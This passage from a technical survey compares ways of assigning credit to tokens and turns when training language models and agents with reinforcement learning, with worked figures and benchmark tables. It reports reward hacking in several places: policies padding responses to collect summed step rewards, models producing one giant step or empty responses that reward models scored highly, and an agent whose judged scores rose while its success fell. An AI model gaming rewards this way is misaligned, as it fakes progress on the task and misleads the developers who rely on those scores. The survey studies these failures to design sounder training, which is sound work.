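| RhoMath 1.1B, GSM8K | 44.6% | 50.1% | 53.4% |
| RhoMath 1.1B, MATH | 17.8% | 18.1% | 23.0% |
| DeepSeekMath 7B, GSM8K | 74.8% | 78.9% | 80.1% |
| DeepSeekMath 7B, MATH | 36.4% | 42.8% | 46.0% |

The extra continuations made each training step take up to twice as long as PPO's for the larger model and up to five times as long for the smaller one. VinePPO still reached PPO's best accuracy on MATH in about two-thirds of the time PPO took for the larger model and a third for the smaller. It also doesn't need PPO's critic, which takes 112 GB of memory for a 7-billion-parameter model. But the responses had at most 1,024 tokens, and longer reasoning would need more restarts, each with more text to generate.

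Kazemnejad and colleagues attribute VinePPO's gain over PPO to better value estimates. Going by the formulas, the runs also differed in how they computed advantages, since PPO used λ = 1, which subtracts the critic's prediction from the final reward, while VinePPO took the difference between neighbouring values.

The researchers' tests showed that the critic's estimates were poor. They computed reference values by running 256 continuations from each step of DeepSeekMath 7B's responses to MATH problems. The critic's predictions were off by 0.11 on average, compared with 0.03 for VinePPO's estimates, and it sometimes gave high values to states with almost no chance of success. Its errors grew towards the end of a response, while VinePPO's shrank. The researchers also sampled five possible next steps from the same point and checked whether each method gave the best one the highest value. For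 most of training, the critic did little better than the 20% expected by chance.

Yet the critic was well trained by a standard measure, explained variance, which ranged from 0.7 to 0.9. It had probably learned which problems were hard, which explains much of the variation in rewards, but not which next step was better. Only knowing which step is better helps to assign credit within a response.

Most steps make little difference to the model's chance of success. In one response to a problem about complex numbers, that chance was 40% until the model expanded a product correctly and 100% from then on, so that step had an advantage of +0.6 and the other four had zero. *Segment Policy Optimization* (2025) therefore estimates advantages for longer segments, which requires fewer restarts. The advantage of a segment from state s to s′ is again the change in estimated value, V̂(s′) − V̂(s), and the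 algorithm can give it to every token in the segment.

A second version gives the segment's advantage only to tokens the model had given a low probability, on the assumption that they caused most of the change. This assigns credit more precisely but makes the average update less accurate, because the updates at a position no longer fully cancel when the algorithm drops those for likely tokens.

Restarting is harder for agents because, as Zhang points out, giving an agent the same text again doesn't restore the web page, files or other software it was using. Even for plain text, rereading the beginning may not reproduce the exact internal state of the original run, which adds some noise to the estimates.

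### Judging each step

Restarts measure the value of a step once and then discard the result. Developers can instead train a process reward model, which can score the steps of new responses without restarts. Lightman and colleagues, in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), trained such a model on human judgements of steps in solutions to mathematics problems. Human labels are too expensive to collect for every new task, so a later method, Math-Shepherd, generates labels automatically. As Zhang describes it, the algorithm samples continuations from each step and labels the step correct if enough of them reach the right answer. VinePPO measures steps in a similar way, but Math-Shepherd trains a separate model on the results.

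Implicit process rewards don't need step labels at all. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024) trains a language model π_φ as a reward model for whole responses and defines its score as

r(y) = β log( π_φ(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) = Σₜ β log( π_φ(yₜ | sₜ) / π_ref(yₜ | sₜ) )

The training data contain only whole responses and their outcomes. Training raises the score r for correct responses and lowers it for wrong ones. Since r is a sum over tokens, each term, β log(π_φ/π_ref), can serve as the reward for one token. With β = 0.05, a token with a probability of 0.6 under π_φ and 0.3 under the reference model gets a reward of +0.035, and a token with probabilities of 0.02 and 0.2 gets −0.115. Adding Math-Shepherd's step labels to the training data brought no further improvement.

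*MT-RewardTree* (2025), a paper on machine translation, interprets the running total of these rewards as a value similar to Q, so each token's reward is the change in that value. Mathematically, the total after token t is

qₜ = β log E_ref[ exp(r(y) / β) | y₍≤t₎ ]

where the average E_ref covers continuations written by the reference model. The implicit reward therefore concerns how the reference model would finish the response, with extra weight on the best endings. This isn't quite the same as the expected reward of the model in training.

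PRIME, a method from 2025, uses implicit rewards during reinforcement learning. According to *Beyond Pipelines* (2025), a survey of agent training, earlier work had used them only to judge finished responses. In PRIME, the policy writes a batch of responses, a checker marks each one right or wrong, and the algorithm uses these marks to update the reward model. The algorithm then computes a reward for every token, converts the rewards to advantages and uses them to update the policy. PRIME needs neither restarts nor step labels, but developers have to keep training a second language model. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) says that PRIME works only for tasks with right-or-wrong outcomes.

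Zhang also covers SPRO, which obtains step rewards without a separate reward model and reportedly made training 3.4 times as efficient as GRPO.

When step rewards are added up, a policy can collect more reward by adding steps, which a single final score doesn't allow. Suppose a process reward model gives the median function's three steps 0.9, 0.1 and 0.9. The failed response then gets a total of 1.9, while a sound one with three steps of 0.9 gets 2.7. But if the policy added five sentences that correctly restate the problem, each worth 0.9, the failed response would get 6.4. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) explains that adding up step rewards also adds up the reward model's errors, so the policy can gain reward from steps with undeservedly high scores.

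A method called PURE addresses this by valuing a state according to the worst step still to come. Before the update, it multiplies each step's reward rᵢ by a weight that is largest for the lowest reward:

wᵢ = exp(−rᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(−rⱼ / T)

At a temperature T of 0.1, the failed response gets about 0.1 with or without the padding, and the sound response gets 0.9. PURE also includes the checker's result for the final answer, so a response that looks good but is wrong still loses reward.

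Whether step rewards preserve the true average depends on their sum. If each reward is the change in an estimate of the final outcome, and the last estimate equals the checker's reward, R, then the rewards from any step onwards add up to R minus the estimate before that step. Errors in the estimates in between cancel, and the estimate before the step acts as a baseline. Separate scores for good steps don't cancel, so the policy learns to accumulate them. Implicit rewards are changes in a running total, but that total ends at the reward model's score instead of the checker's. Used alone, they lead the policy to maximise the reward model's score even where it is wrong.

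### Dividing the shared score

Some methods multiply GRPO's single score by a different number for each token. This preserves the direction of the average update at a position only if the multiplier doesn't depend on the token drawn there or on anything that comes later. Suppose 90% of continuations from some point in a response pass, and the baseline is 0.75. Two equally good phrases at that point then both have an average weight of +0.15. Doubling both weights leaves them equal, so the update still favours neither. But if one phrase has a multiplier of 1.5 and the other 0.5, their average weights become +0.225 and +0.075, and the update favours the first phrase even though it is no better than the second.

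**Distance from the end.** PPO's advantage estimate sums over later prediction errors. An eligibility trace does the same calculation from the other end, by sending each prediction error back to earlier tokens with a weight that fades with distance. Parthasarathi, Reymond and colleagues (2025), in *GRPO-λ*, write this as

Σₜ Aₜ gₜ = Σₜ δₜ Σₗ (γλ)ˡ gₜ₋ₗ

where gₜ is the gradient of the log-probability of token t, and l runs from 0 to t. The prediction errors δₜ normally require a critic. GRPO-λ has none, so it uses the response's GRPO advantage A in place of every δₜ. One pass of the algorithm samples a group, computes A as usual, and adds up the log-probabilities with these fading weights before the update.

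With γ = 1 and before clipping, the n-th token from the end then gets a total weight of

A (1 − λⁿ) / (1 − λ)

With λ = 0.99, the last token gets A, the tenth from the end gets 9.6A and the hundredth gets 63A. Much earlier tokens all get about 100A. The weights depend on how far a token is from the end, not on whether it mattered. If all responses had the same length, the weights would only rescale the average update at each position. In practice, the remaining length depends on later tokens, so the weights introduce some bias.

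On average over four training sets, GRPO-λ raised a 7-billion-parameter model's mean accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks from 42.9% to 45.1%. A 3-billion-parameter model improved from 14.2% to 20.0%, and two 1.5-billion-parameter models gained 1.2 and 2.8 points. GRPO-λ took about as long to run as GRPO, but training was less stable.

The traces may not be the reason for these gains. A simpler variant did about as well in training, even though its weights grow from the first token onwards, which is almost the reverse pattern. GRPO-λ also keeps negative advantages no lower than −0.1, which reduces most penalties. The experiments are therefore better evidence that the whole method works than that rewards reach the right tokens.

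**Entropy.** Like HAPO, *GTPO and GRPO-S* (2025) uses token entropy to divide the credit, but it compares tokens at the same position in different correct responses. The method keeps the total positive reward at each position unchanged. One formula with this property gives token t in correct response i the reward

α₁ + α₂ nₜ Hᵢₜ / Σₖ Hₖₜ, with α₁ + α₂ = 1

Here Hᵢₜ is the token's entropy, and the sum runs over the nₜ correct responses long enough to reach position t. Suppose two correct responses have entropies of 1.5 and 0.5 bits at their fortieth tokens, and both α's are 0.5. The two tokens then get 1.25 and 0.75 instead of 1 each. The calculation takes almost no compute, but the fortieth tokens of two responses may be unrelated.

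Entropy depends on the context, not on the token drawn, so this rule mostly changes how much each position counts. The weighting introduces a bias, and the paper proves that this bias disappears if the entropies of successful responses become equal as training continues. Once they were equal, however, the weighting would no longer distinguish between those responses.

**Influence on the answer.** *Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning* gives more credit to tokens that strongly affect the model's final answer. OAR-P, the more exact version, replaces one token of the finished reasoning with a blank and measures how the probabilities of the answer change:

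Iₜ = KL( P_final ‖ P_final without token t )

The algorithm then increases the advantages of influential tokens and reduces those of the others, while keeping the total the same. OAR-P needs a separate pass through the model for every token it tests, so a response of 1,000 tokens needs about 1,000 passes. OAR-G approximates the same influence with a single backward pass, using the gradient of the answer with respect to the input. Both versions did significantly better than GRPO on mathematics benchmarks. OAR-P did best, but OAR-G came close with almost no extra computation.

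Removing a word from finished reasoning doesn't show what would have followed if the model had written something else there. If OAR-P blanks out part of the plan in the median function, the code after the plan remains and still leads to 3.5, so the plan would seem unimportant even if it had determined everything after it. Bogdan and colleagues found something similar when they forced a model to answer early, which made calculations seem more important than plans. A token's influence also doesn't show whether the token made the answer right or wrong, so the direction of the update still comes from the shared advantage. Because the influence depends on the token drawn and the text after it, the average update no longer follows the true advantage.

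**Reward-model gradients.** When a reward model scores the whole response, its gradient shows which small changes to each token's numerical representation would raise the score. Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients*, use this to divide GRPO's advantage. A backward pass through the frozen reward model gives gₜ, the direction in which to change the logits at position t to raise the score. They compare it with kₜ, the direction that makes the sampled token more likely:

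dₜ = gₜ · kₜ

wₜ = T exp(A dₜ / τ) / Σᵤ exp(A dᵤ / τ)

Each token's new advantage is A wₜ. T is the number of tokens in the response, so the weights average 1. The temperature τ limits how unequal the weights can be, and in the main experiments no token's weight exceeded 4. If three tokens have dₜ values of 1, 0 and −1, A is +1 and τ is 1, their weights are 2.00, 0.73 and 0.27. If A is −1 instead, the weights reverse and the third token gets the largest penalty. One penalised response listed the Amazon's rainfall under "Tap water", and the word "water" got an especially large weight.

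Hu and colleagues tested this on general instructions instead of mathematics. The table gives the percentage of each model's responses that beat the reference answers on the AlpacaEval benchmark.

| Starting model | GRPO | With reward-model gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, base version | 37.4% | 49.6% |
| Qwen3-14B, instruction-trained version | 72.8% | 73.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base version | 9.7% | 12.6% |
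| Llama-3.1-8B, instruction-trained version | 21.6% | 27.1% |

Training took only 5.7% to 9.1% more GPU time. The gain for the instruction-trained Qwen model was smaller than the variation between runs, but a control experiment with the base version supports the method. When Hu and colleagues shuffled the weights among the tokens of each response, the win rate fell to 32.6%, below GRPO's, so it mattered which tokens got the larger weights.

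The weights provably increase the predicted improvement in the reward model's score, but the proof covers only small changes and independent logits, and replacing one word with another is not a small change. The weights also depend on the sampled token and the rest of the response, so this method, too, does not preserve the true average. It requires the gradient of a reward model that uses the same tokens as the policy, so it cannot use a program that only checks the final answer, which has no gradient.

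### Comparing with a teacher

In on-policy distillation, a student model writes the responses and a teacher model assigns its own probabilities to every token. The company Thinking Machines Lab described the approach in a post in October 2025. Training minimises the divergence between the two models at each position of the student's response:

L = Σₜ KL( π_student(· | sₜ) ‖ π_teacher(· | sₜ) )

As Li and colleagues show in *OPPO*, this amounts to a REINFORCE update in which the sampled token has the weight

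log π_teacher(yₜ | sₜ) − log π_student(yₜ | sₜ)

The table gives invented probabilities for three parts of the median function, each treated as one token.

| Part of the response | Student's probability | Teacher's probability | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| The plan to sort | 0.80 | 0.90 | +0.12 |
| "Here is the function" | 0.50 | 0.20 | −0.92 |
| The faulty index | 0.10 | 0.001 | −4.61 |

The faulty index gets by far the largest penalty, after a single response and without testing the code. Processing the finished text once with the teacher takes much less compute than generating new continuations. But the harmless phrase also gets a penalty, because the teacher would have worded it differently. On average, the update moves the student towards the teacher, whether or not the difference between them affects the reward. The update also treats each position separately, ignoring how one token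 changes the context for the student's later tokens.

For one particular teacher, though, the weights would follow the reward. Imagine a teacher that chose each token with exactly the frequency it has among the student's successful responses. By Bayes' rule, its probability for token a would be π(a | s) Q(s, a) / V(s), and the weight would be

log( Q(s, a) / V(s) )

This credit has the same sign as the token's true advantage. In the example with two opening plans, sorting first would get +0.13, compared with a true advantage of +0.10, and not sorting would get −0.76, compared with −0.40.

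*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) introduced SDPO, which can approximate such a teacher without a second, stronger model. The teacher is the same model with extra information in its prompt. In the form described in *DemoPSD* (2026), this information is the correct answer or a verified solution. The student generates a response from the question alone, the teacher computes probabilities for the same response using the extra information, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. No gradient passes through the teacher, because training could otherwise also reduce the difference between them by making the teacher's predictions depend less on the answer.

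The extra information can also be written feedback. *MulFeRL* (2026) implements SDPO with comments from GPT-4o and uses a slowly updated copy of the student as the teacher. With either kind of information, the method scores the tokens without needing more responses.

However, a teacher model that has seen the answer may favour tokens that resemble the answer over tokens that would help find it. With the answer 2.5 in its prompt, it could raise the probability of writing "2.5" straight away and lower the probability of checking the code.

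### Adding up the evidence

OPPO, the method of Li and colleagues, starts from the same comparison but keeps a running estimate of whether the response will succeed. For each token, it computes

eₜ = log π(yₜ | x, y\*, y₍<t₎) − log π(yₜ | x, y₍<t₎)

where y\* is the correct answer. The model π can be the student itself or a larger model. Li and colleagues treat eₜ as evidence about the outcome. By Bayes' rule, such evidence adds to the log-odds of success, ℓₜ = log( Vₜ / (1 − Vₜ) ), so that

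ℓₜ₊₁ = ℓₜ + eₜ

Aₜ = σ(ℓₜ₊₁) − σ(ℓₜ) ≈ Vₜ (1 − Vₜ) eₜ

The logistic function σ turns log-odds back into a probability. The factor Vₜ(1 − Vₜ) is largest when success and failure are equally likely and close to zero when one of them is nearly certain.

For a group of eight responses with two correct, the starting estimate of the chance of success is (2 + 1) / (8 + 2), or 0.3. The added 1 and 2 keep the estimate away from 0 and 1 when every response fails or passes. If a token then has eₜ = −2, the estimate falls from 0.3 to 0.055, an advantage of about −0.25. A second token with the same evidence lowers it only to 0.008, an advantage of about −0.05. On-policy distillation would have given both tokens the same penalty.

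These advantages would equal the true ones if the evidence were exact. Bayes' rule requires the ratio between a token's probability in successful responses and its probability in failed ones, but OPPO replaces the probability in failed responses with the model's ordinary probability. Li and colleagues note that this approximation is worst when the chance of success is about 50%, which is also where the method assigns the most credit. In their measurements, the total credit deviated further from the actual outcome in longer responses.

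Li and colleagues also change the signs before the update so that every token in a correct response gets a positive advantage and every token in a wrong one gets a negative advantage. The calculation above determines only the size. Without this step, the update could reward tokens in a wrong response merely for matching the correct answer. When they removed it, accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 49.5% to 43.0%, below GRPO's 46.4%.

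But the change of sign can make the average update wrong even if every estimate is right. Suppose the model chooses an unusual plan 10% of the time and passes with it 40% of the time, while its usual plan passes 30% of the time. The true advantage is +0.09 for the unusual plan and −0.01 for the usual one. After the sign change, the unusual plan gets +0.09 in the 40% of its responses that pass and −0.09 in the rest, an average of −0.018. The usual plan averages −0.004, so the update favours the worse plan. OPPO then normalises the advantages across the group, but the update still favours the same plan.

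OPPO needs one extra pass over each response when the evidence comes from the student. Using a larger model instead takes more compute but gives better results. The table shows the accuracy of the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B-Instruct after training with each method.

| Method | MATH-500 | AMC 2023 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 72.8% | 54.0% | 46.4% |
| SDPO | 74.6% | 56.5% | 48.2% |
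| OPPO with the student's own evidence | 76.0% | 58.5% | 49.5% |
| OPPO with evidence from a 32-billion-parameter model | 77.4% | 60.0% | 51.3% |

The third row is the fairer test of the idea, since the last row also gives the student access to a stronger model. Using eₜ alone, without the running estimate or limits on extreme values, gave 46.5% on AIME 2024, almost the same as GRPO. Removing only the running estimate gave 46.8%. Much of OPPO's gain on this test therefore seems to come from the running estimate, which indicates when the outcome is already settled.

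The gain over GRPO was also concentrated in long responses. On MATH-500, it was 0.7 points for responses of up to 256 tokens and 10.8 points for those of more than 1,024. Less noise would produce this pattern, because the noise from a shared score grows with length. However, models trained with the two methods may write long responses to different problems, so the groups aren't strictly comparable.

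## Is finer credit worth its cost?

For a single response of a few thousand tokens, a shared score usually works well enough, and a developer can reduce its noise by sampling more responses. The case for finer credit is stronger when an agent works through dozens of turns, because extra trajectories take a lot of compute and one early mistake can lower the credit for many sound steps. How much finer credit helps on a fixed compute budget is still unknown. Zhang found no paper that systematically compares many trajectories with crude credit against fewer trajectories with precise credit.

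Averaging over n trajectories divides the variance of an update by n. So, as a rough rule, a method that uses c times as much compute per trajectory but keeps the average update the same has to cut the variance by a factor of more than c to be better than sampling more trajectories. Many of the methods that use less compute also change the average update, and extra samples can't remove that error.

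### The case for a shared score

GRPO needs only a group of responses and their scores, so developers don't have to train or store a critic. Because it doesn't score individual steps, it also avoids errors in scoring them. It worked well enough to train DeepSeek-R1, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* describes it as rapidly becoming the standard for agents too.

DeepSeek's researchers tried process reward models early in the R1 project but dropped them. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) cites the reasons from DeepSeek's report. The researchers found it hard to define a step in general reasoning and to judge whether an intermediate step was correct. They also wrote that a learned model of step quality "inevitably leads to reward hacking" and needs retraining. They abandoned a search method as well, because the value model that guided it was too hard to train.

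These objections apply to a learned judge of steps, not to finer credit in general. With restarts, for example, nobody has to decide whether a step was correct, and even an awkward division into steps doesn't change the average update.

Another experiment supports the concern about reward hacking. *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (2025) trained a step-scoring model on 10,000 trajectories, then trained an agent to earn rewards from that model. The agent's step rewards on validation tasks kept rising, while its success rate peaked and then fell. The paper suggests that the agent had drifted too far from the behaviour the scoring model was trained on, or that the scoring model was trained on too few trajectories.

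In mathematics, language models have learned to exploit the division into steps. *Stop Summation* (2025), the paper behind PURE, describes a model that ended up writing a single enormous step because the baseline penalised responses with more steps. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026), one scoring model gave high rewards to empty or nonsensical responses, and the language model learned to produce them. A second scoring model, trained without step labels, worked for much longer, but eventually the language model wrote only one step and then ended its response. Training a third scoring model on the second's labels eliminated these trivial responses, but the language model then put its entire solution into one long step.

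Adding the checker's result to the step rewards helps but isn't a complete solution. When *Stop Summation* combined the two but doubled the step rewards, training collapsed at step 365.

### One score for dozens of turns

In the set-up that *Self-Credit* (2026) describes, an agent's only reward is 1 or 0 for its final answer, however many turns it took. Zhang gives typical lengths for several kinds of task:

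| Task | Turns | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 1 | 200–800 |
| Hard competition mathematics | 1 | 10,000–30,000 or more |
| Simulated household tasks and online shopping | 5–20 | 5,000–30,000 |
| Web navigation | 10–30 | 30,000–100,000 |
| Software repair | 20–100 or more | 100,000–500,000 or more |
| Operating a desktop computer | 50–100 | 200,000–1,000,000 |

Suppose an agent succeeds half the time, but only 5% of the time after a certain wrong tool call at turn 3. With a shared baseline of 0.5, every turn after that call gets a weight of −0.5 in 95% of the trajectories that contain it and +0.5 in the rest. The negative average cancels out across the options available at each turn, but the large weights make the updates noisy.

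If the baseline at those turns were 0.05, the chance of success after the mistake, the weights would be −0.05 for a failure and +0.95 for a success. The average squared weight would fall from 0.25 to 0.0475, so the later turns would contribute about a fifth as much noise. Getting the same reduction at those turns by sampling more would take about five times as many trajectories. *Drowning in Routine* (2026) makes the related point that routine turns add variance to the gradient but no signal on average. Zhang cautions that the number of turns alone doesn't determine the variance, which also depends on the baseline and on how the agent's actions are related.

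RAGEN, a 2025 study of agent training that Zhang discusses, reports that agents trained with GRPO began to repeat themselves, for instance by calling the same tool with the same inputs. The paper calls this failure the echo trap. Zhang attributes it to a training signal too noisy to separate useful actions from redundant ones. RAGEN's remedy gives less weight to actions whose credit is very uncertain, which reduces the effect of the noise but doesn't identify the turn that caused the failure. The result shows that a shared score can fail in long tasks, but not that it always does.

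Some developers keep the shared score and adjust it for the number of turns. In the version of GRPO that *When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) studies, the algorithm copies each trajectory's reward to all its turns before it computes the mean and standard deviation. With Sᵢ turns in trajectory i and M turns in the whole group, the mean is

μ = (1/M) Σᵢ Sᵢ Rᵢ

Suppose one agent in a group of two succeeds in 5 turns and the other fails after 45. Ordinary GRPO would give them advantages of +1 and −1. Counting each reward once per turn instead makes the mean 5/50, or 0.1, and the standard deviation 0.3, so the advantages are +3 and −0.33. If all turns are equally long, the success and the failure then have the same total weight. But each of the 45 turns still gets the same penalty, whether or not it caused the failure.

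### Giving credit to turns

Turn-level credit gives each turn its own advantage, which all the tokens in that turn share. This is much coarser than crediting single tokens, but it suits agents because a turn ends where the environment responds.

GiGPO, a method from 2025, does this by comparing actions that different agents took in the same situation. Suppose eight agents are shopping for the same product and four of them reach the same page of search results, perhaps after different searches. Two open the right product and succeed. The other two open a wrong one, but one of them goes back and succeeds, while the other fails. The four agents that never reach the page all fail.

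| Choice on the results page | Final rewards | Average weight, baseline from all eight (0.375) | Average weight, baseline from the four on the page (0.75) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right product | 1, 1 | +0.625 | +0.25 |
| Wrong product | 1, 0 | +0.125 | −0.25 |

Choosing the right product gets 0.5 more credit than the other choice with either baseline. The local baseline removes the credit that both choices got just because the agents had reached a good page. GRPO can make this comparison only between agents whose text is identical up to the choice, whereas GiGPO can match agents that reached the page by different routes. GiGPO uses this comparison alongside GRPO's comparison of whole trajectories.

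If only one agent reaches a page, there is nothing to compare it with. *Proximity-Based Multi-Turn Optimization* (2026) therefore replaces exact matching with a comparison that gives more weight to situations closer in meaning. The paper reports consistent improvements, but mainly for models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters.

A critic can make the comparison without repeated situations. Turn-PPO treats each complete turn as one action, so its critic makes only one prediction per turn. For the software agent with about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens, that would be about 64 predictions instead of 131,000. SWEET-RL gives its critic information that the agent doesn't have, such as the correct answer. Other methods use a language model to judge each turn, or run an automatic check where one exists, for example on the result of a database query.

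According to *Learning CLI Agents with Structured Action Credit under Selective Observation* (2026), credit for agents often depends on recurring situations, learned estimates or outside judges. Each approach has its own weakness. A bad baseline from recurring situations mostly adds noise, but an agent can learn the wrong behaviour from a judge's mistake.

Zhang reports that GiGPO did better than matched GRPO runs on simulated household tasks and online shopping, and that Turn-PPO was more stable than PPO and performed better on shopping and a box-pushing puzzle. TARL, which uses a language model as a judge, raised the pass rate on a test of tool use by more than 6%. CARL trains only on actions where the model is uncertain. It performed as well as training on all actions, with 72% fewer gradient updates, but this doesn't mean it needed 72% fewer trajectories, which often take more compute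 than the updates.

Zhang also notes that researchers have tested existing methods on trajectories of 5 to 30 turns, while software agents routinely take 50 to 100 or more. There is therefore the least evidence for the longest tasks, where finer credit should help most.

### Checking the comparisons

Zhang audited 42 papers that propose ways of assigning credit. Fifteen concern reasoning, 23 concern agents or both agents and reasoning, and four concern groups of agents. The counts show what the papers reported, not how good their methods are, and the papers aren't a random sample of the field.

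| What the paper reports | Number of papers out of 42 |
|---|---|
| A matched comparison with credit for whole trajectories | 40 |
| A test that isolates the credit method | 39 |
| The same model, data and budget for both sides | 19 in full, 21 in part |
| The extra cost of the credit method | 21 as a number, 2 as an indirect number, 12 only in words |
| Variation across repeated training runs | 10 |
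| No measure of uncertainty at all | 21 |

Nearly all the papers compare their method with a shared score, but fewer than half use the same model, data and budget for both. In the others, some of the gain could come from extra computation. Only one of the 15 reasoning papers repeated its training runs, compared with nine of the other 27. Many of the gains on mathematics benchmarks are only one to three points, so a second run could easily change which method scores higher.

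Zhang declines to rank the methods because the papers differ so much in their models, tasks and budgets. A fair test would change only how credit is assigned and count every continuation, critic update and judge call towards the budget.

### When part of the state is hidden

An agent's text record may leave out things that affect the result, such as the contents of a database or what another program is doing. An action that looks like a mistake from the record alone may have been the best choice given what the agent knew, or a sensible attempt to find out more. Zhang proves that a record of text, actions and rewards can even leave it unclear whether an action helps or harms.

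The proof describes two possible worlds that produce the same record. For example, suppose an agent reads files, half in an old format and half in a new one, and the record doesn't show each file's format. The agent always uses the old tool on old files and the new tool on new files, and it always succeeds. The table shows the reward for each combination of format and tool, including those the agent never tries.

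| | Old tool, old file | Old tool, new file | New tool, old file | New tool, new file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| World 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In world 1, the new tool reads every file and the old tool reads only half of them, so switching to the new tool raises the average reward by 0.5. In world 2, the same switch lowers it by 0.5. The record contains only the first and last columns, which are identical in both worlds, so no judge, however capable, could tell from it which tool is better.

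The example only works because the agent's choice depends on something missing from the record. In ordinary training, software draws each token at random, using probabilities that depend only on what the model has read. If the record contains all of that text, the choice can't depend on the hidden format, and over many samples the average reward after each choice shows that choice's effect. Hidden state therefore doesn't invalidate the proof that a shared score is right on average. It is a more serious problem for methods that judge actions afterwards from incomplete records, or that use a language model to predict what would have happened otherwise, because their results depend partly on the judge's assumptions about the environment.

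Restoring the state is a more direct way to measure an action's effect. Zhang shows that if software returns the agent to exactly the same situation to try each of two actions, and treats everything afterwards in the same way, the average difference in reward is an unbiased estimate of the effect of choosing one action over the other.

### Restarting from text or from the original state

Restoring a situation can mean giving the model the same text, resuming from its stored calculations, or resetting the environment. Even without an environment, the first two can produce different continuations. As a model writes, it stores intermediate results for each token in the KV cache. If the software later recomputes these results from the text, it may add the same numbers in a different order, which changes the rounding. The order depends on which other requests the computer is handling and on whether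 it processes the text in large chunks or one token at a time. A tiny change in the probabilities can change a sampled token and everything after it.

Matteson (2026), in *Re-feeding Is Not Replaying*, measured the effect using school mathematics problems. He chose positions where the two most likely tokens had similar probabilities. He estimated the sampled token's credit as the success rate of continuations from it minus the success rate of continuations from the alternative. He made each estimate twice from the stored calculations and once from the text, with the same random seeds each time.

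The main experiment used a 7-billion-parameter model and four continuations per token. Restarting from text changed the sign of the estimate at 33.8% of the positions where at least one estimate wasn't zero, compared with 15.1% when repeating the run from the stored calculations. Most of these changes were to or from zero. Only 3.9% of the estimates from text switched between positive and negative, compared with 1.1% in the repeat.

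The errors had no clear bias, so they should largely cancel in methods that average over many steps, such as VinePPO. They are a bigger problem for methods that pick out a few critical tokens. When Matteson selected tokens with an estimated effect of at least 0.5, the selections from text and from stored calculations shared 68% of their combined tokens. Two selections from stored calculations shared 84%. With 16 continuations, these figures rose to 90% and 96%.

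The two runs from stored calculations probably agree so closely partly because they used the same seeds. With new seeds, the continuations would have differed even if the state had been restored perfectly. The comparison therefore isolates the effect of the restart procedure, but it understates the uncertainty of an estimate from four continuations.

Software that always runs the calculations in the same order removed the difference in a test with 106 such positions, but it was somewhat slower. Matteson recommends using it, or resuming the stored calculations where it isn't available. He tested only one kind of problem and one program for running the models. He also discloses a conflict of interest, since he develops a tool for saving a model's state.

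For agents, rounding is a minor problem compared with restarting the environment. A web page may have changed, a service may reject a second request, and resetting a browser or a software project can take from seconds to minutes. AgentPRM avoids restarts by training a critic on complete trajectories. Zhang reports that this method needed about an eighth as many samples as labelling steps through restarts.

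### Choosing by length, cost and the ability to restart

Restarts require many more tokens as trajectories get longer. Four continuations from the start of each step in a 10-step, 500-token answer add about 11,000 tokens. For the software agent with 64 turns and 131,000 tokens, four continuations from every turn would add about 17 million. Restarting from only three turns would add about 800,000 if they were evenly spaced, but the developer then has to choose the right turns. One option is to pick turns where the next action is uncertain, though an uncertain choice may not affect the outcome.

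Zhang conjectures that more samples are the better use of computation for short reasoning tasks and that finer credit becomes worth its cost as trajectories grow. The noise calculation points the same way. Together with the limits on restoring states, it suggests the following choices, none of which a matched comparison has yet confirmed:

| Situation | Reasonable choice |
|---|---|
| Short response, cheap sampling, reliable checker | A shared score, with more responses per prompt |
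| Response of 10,000 tokens or more, reliable checker | A shared score with a separate baseline for each position, or restarts from a few points |
| Agent with 5 to 20 turns, in a simulator where situations recur | Comparison of actions from the same situation |
| Agent with dozens of turns, in an environment that software can save and restore cheaply | Restarts from a few uncertain turns |
| Agent with dozens of turns, in an environment that software can't restore | A critic that predicts the final result after each turn |

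In the last case, a language model that judges each turn is easier to set up than a critic, but riskier as a source of reward. A developer who uses one should keep the final result in the reward and check that the success rate rises along with the judge's scores. If the scores rise while the success rate falls, the agent is learning to get higher scores from the judge without getting better at the task.
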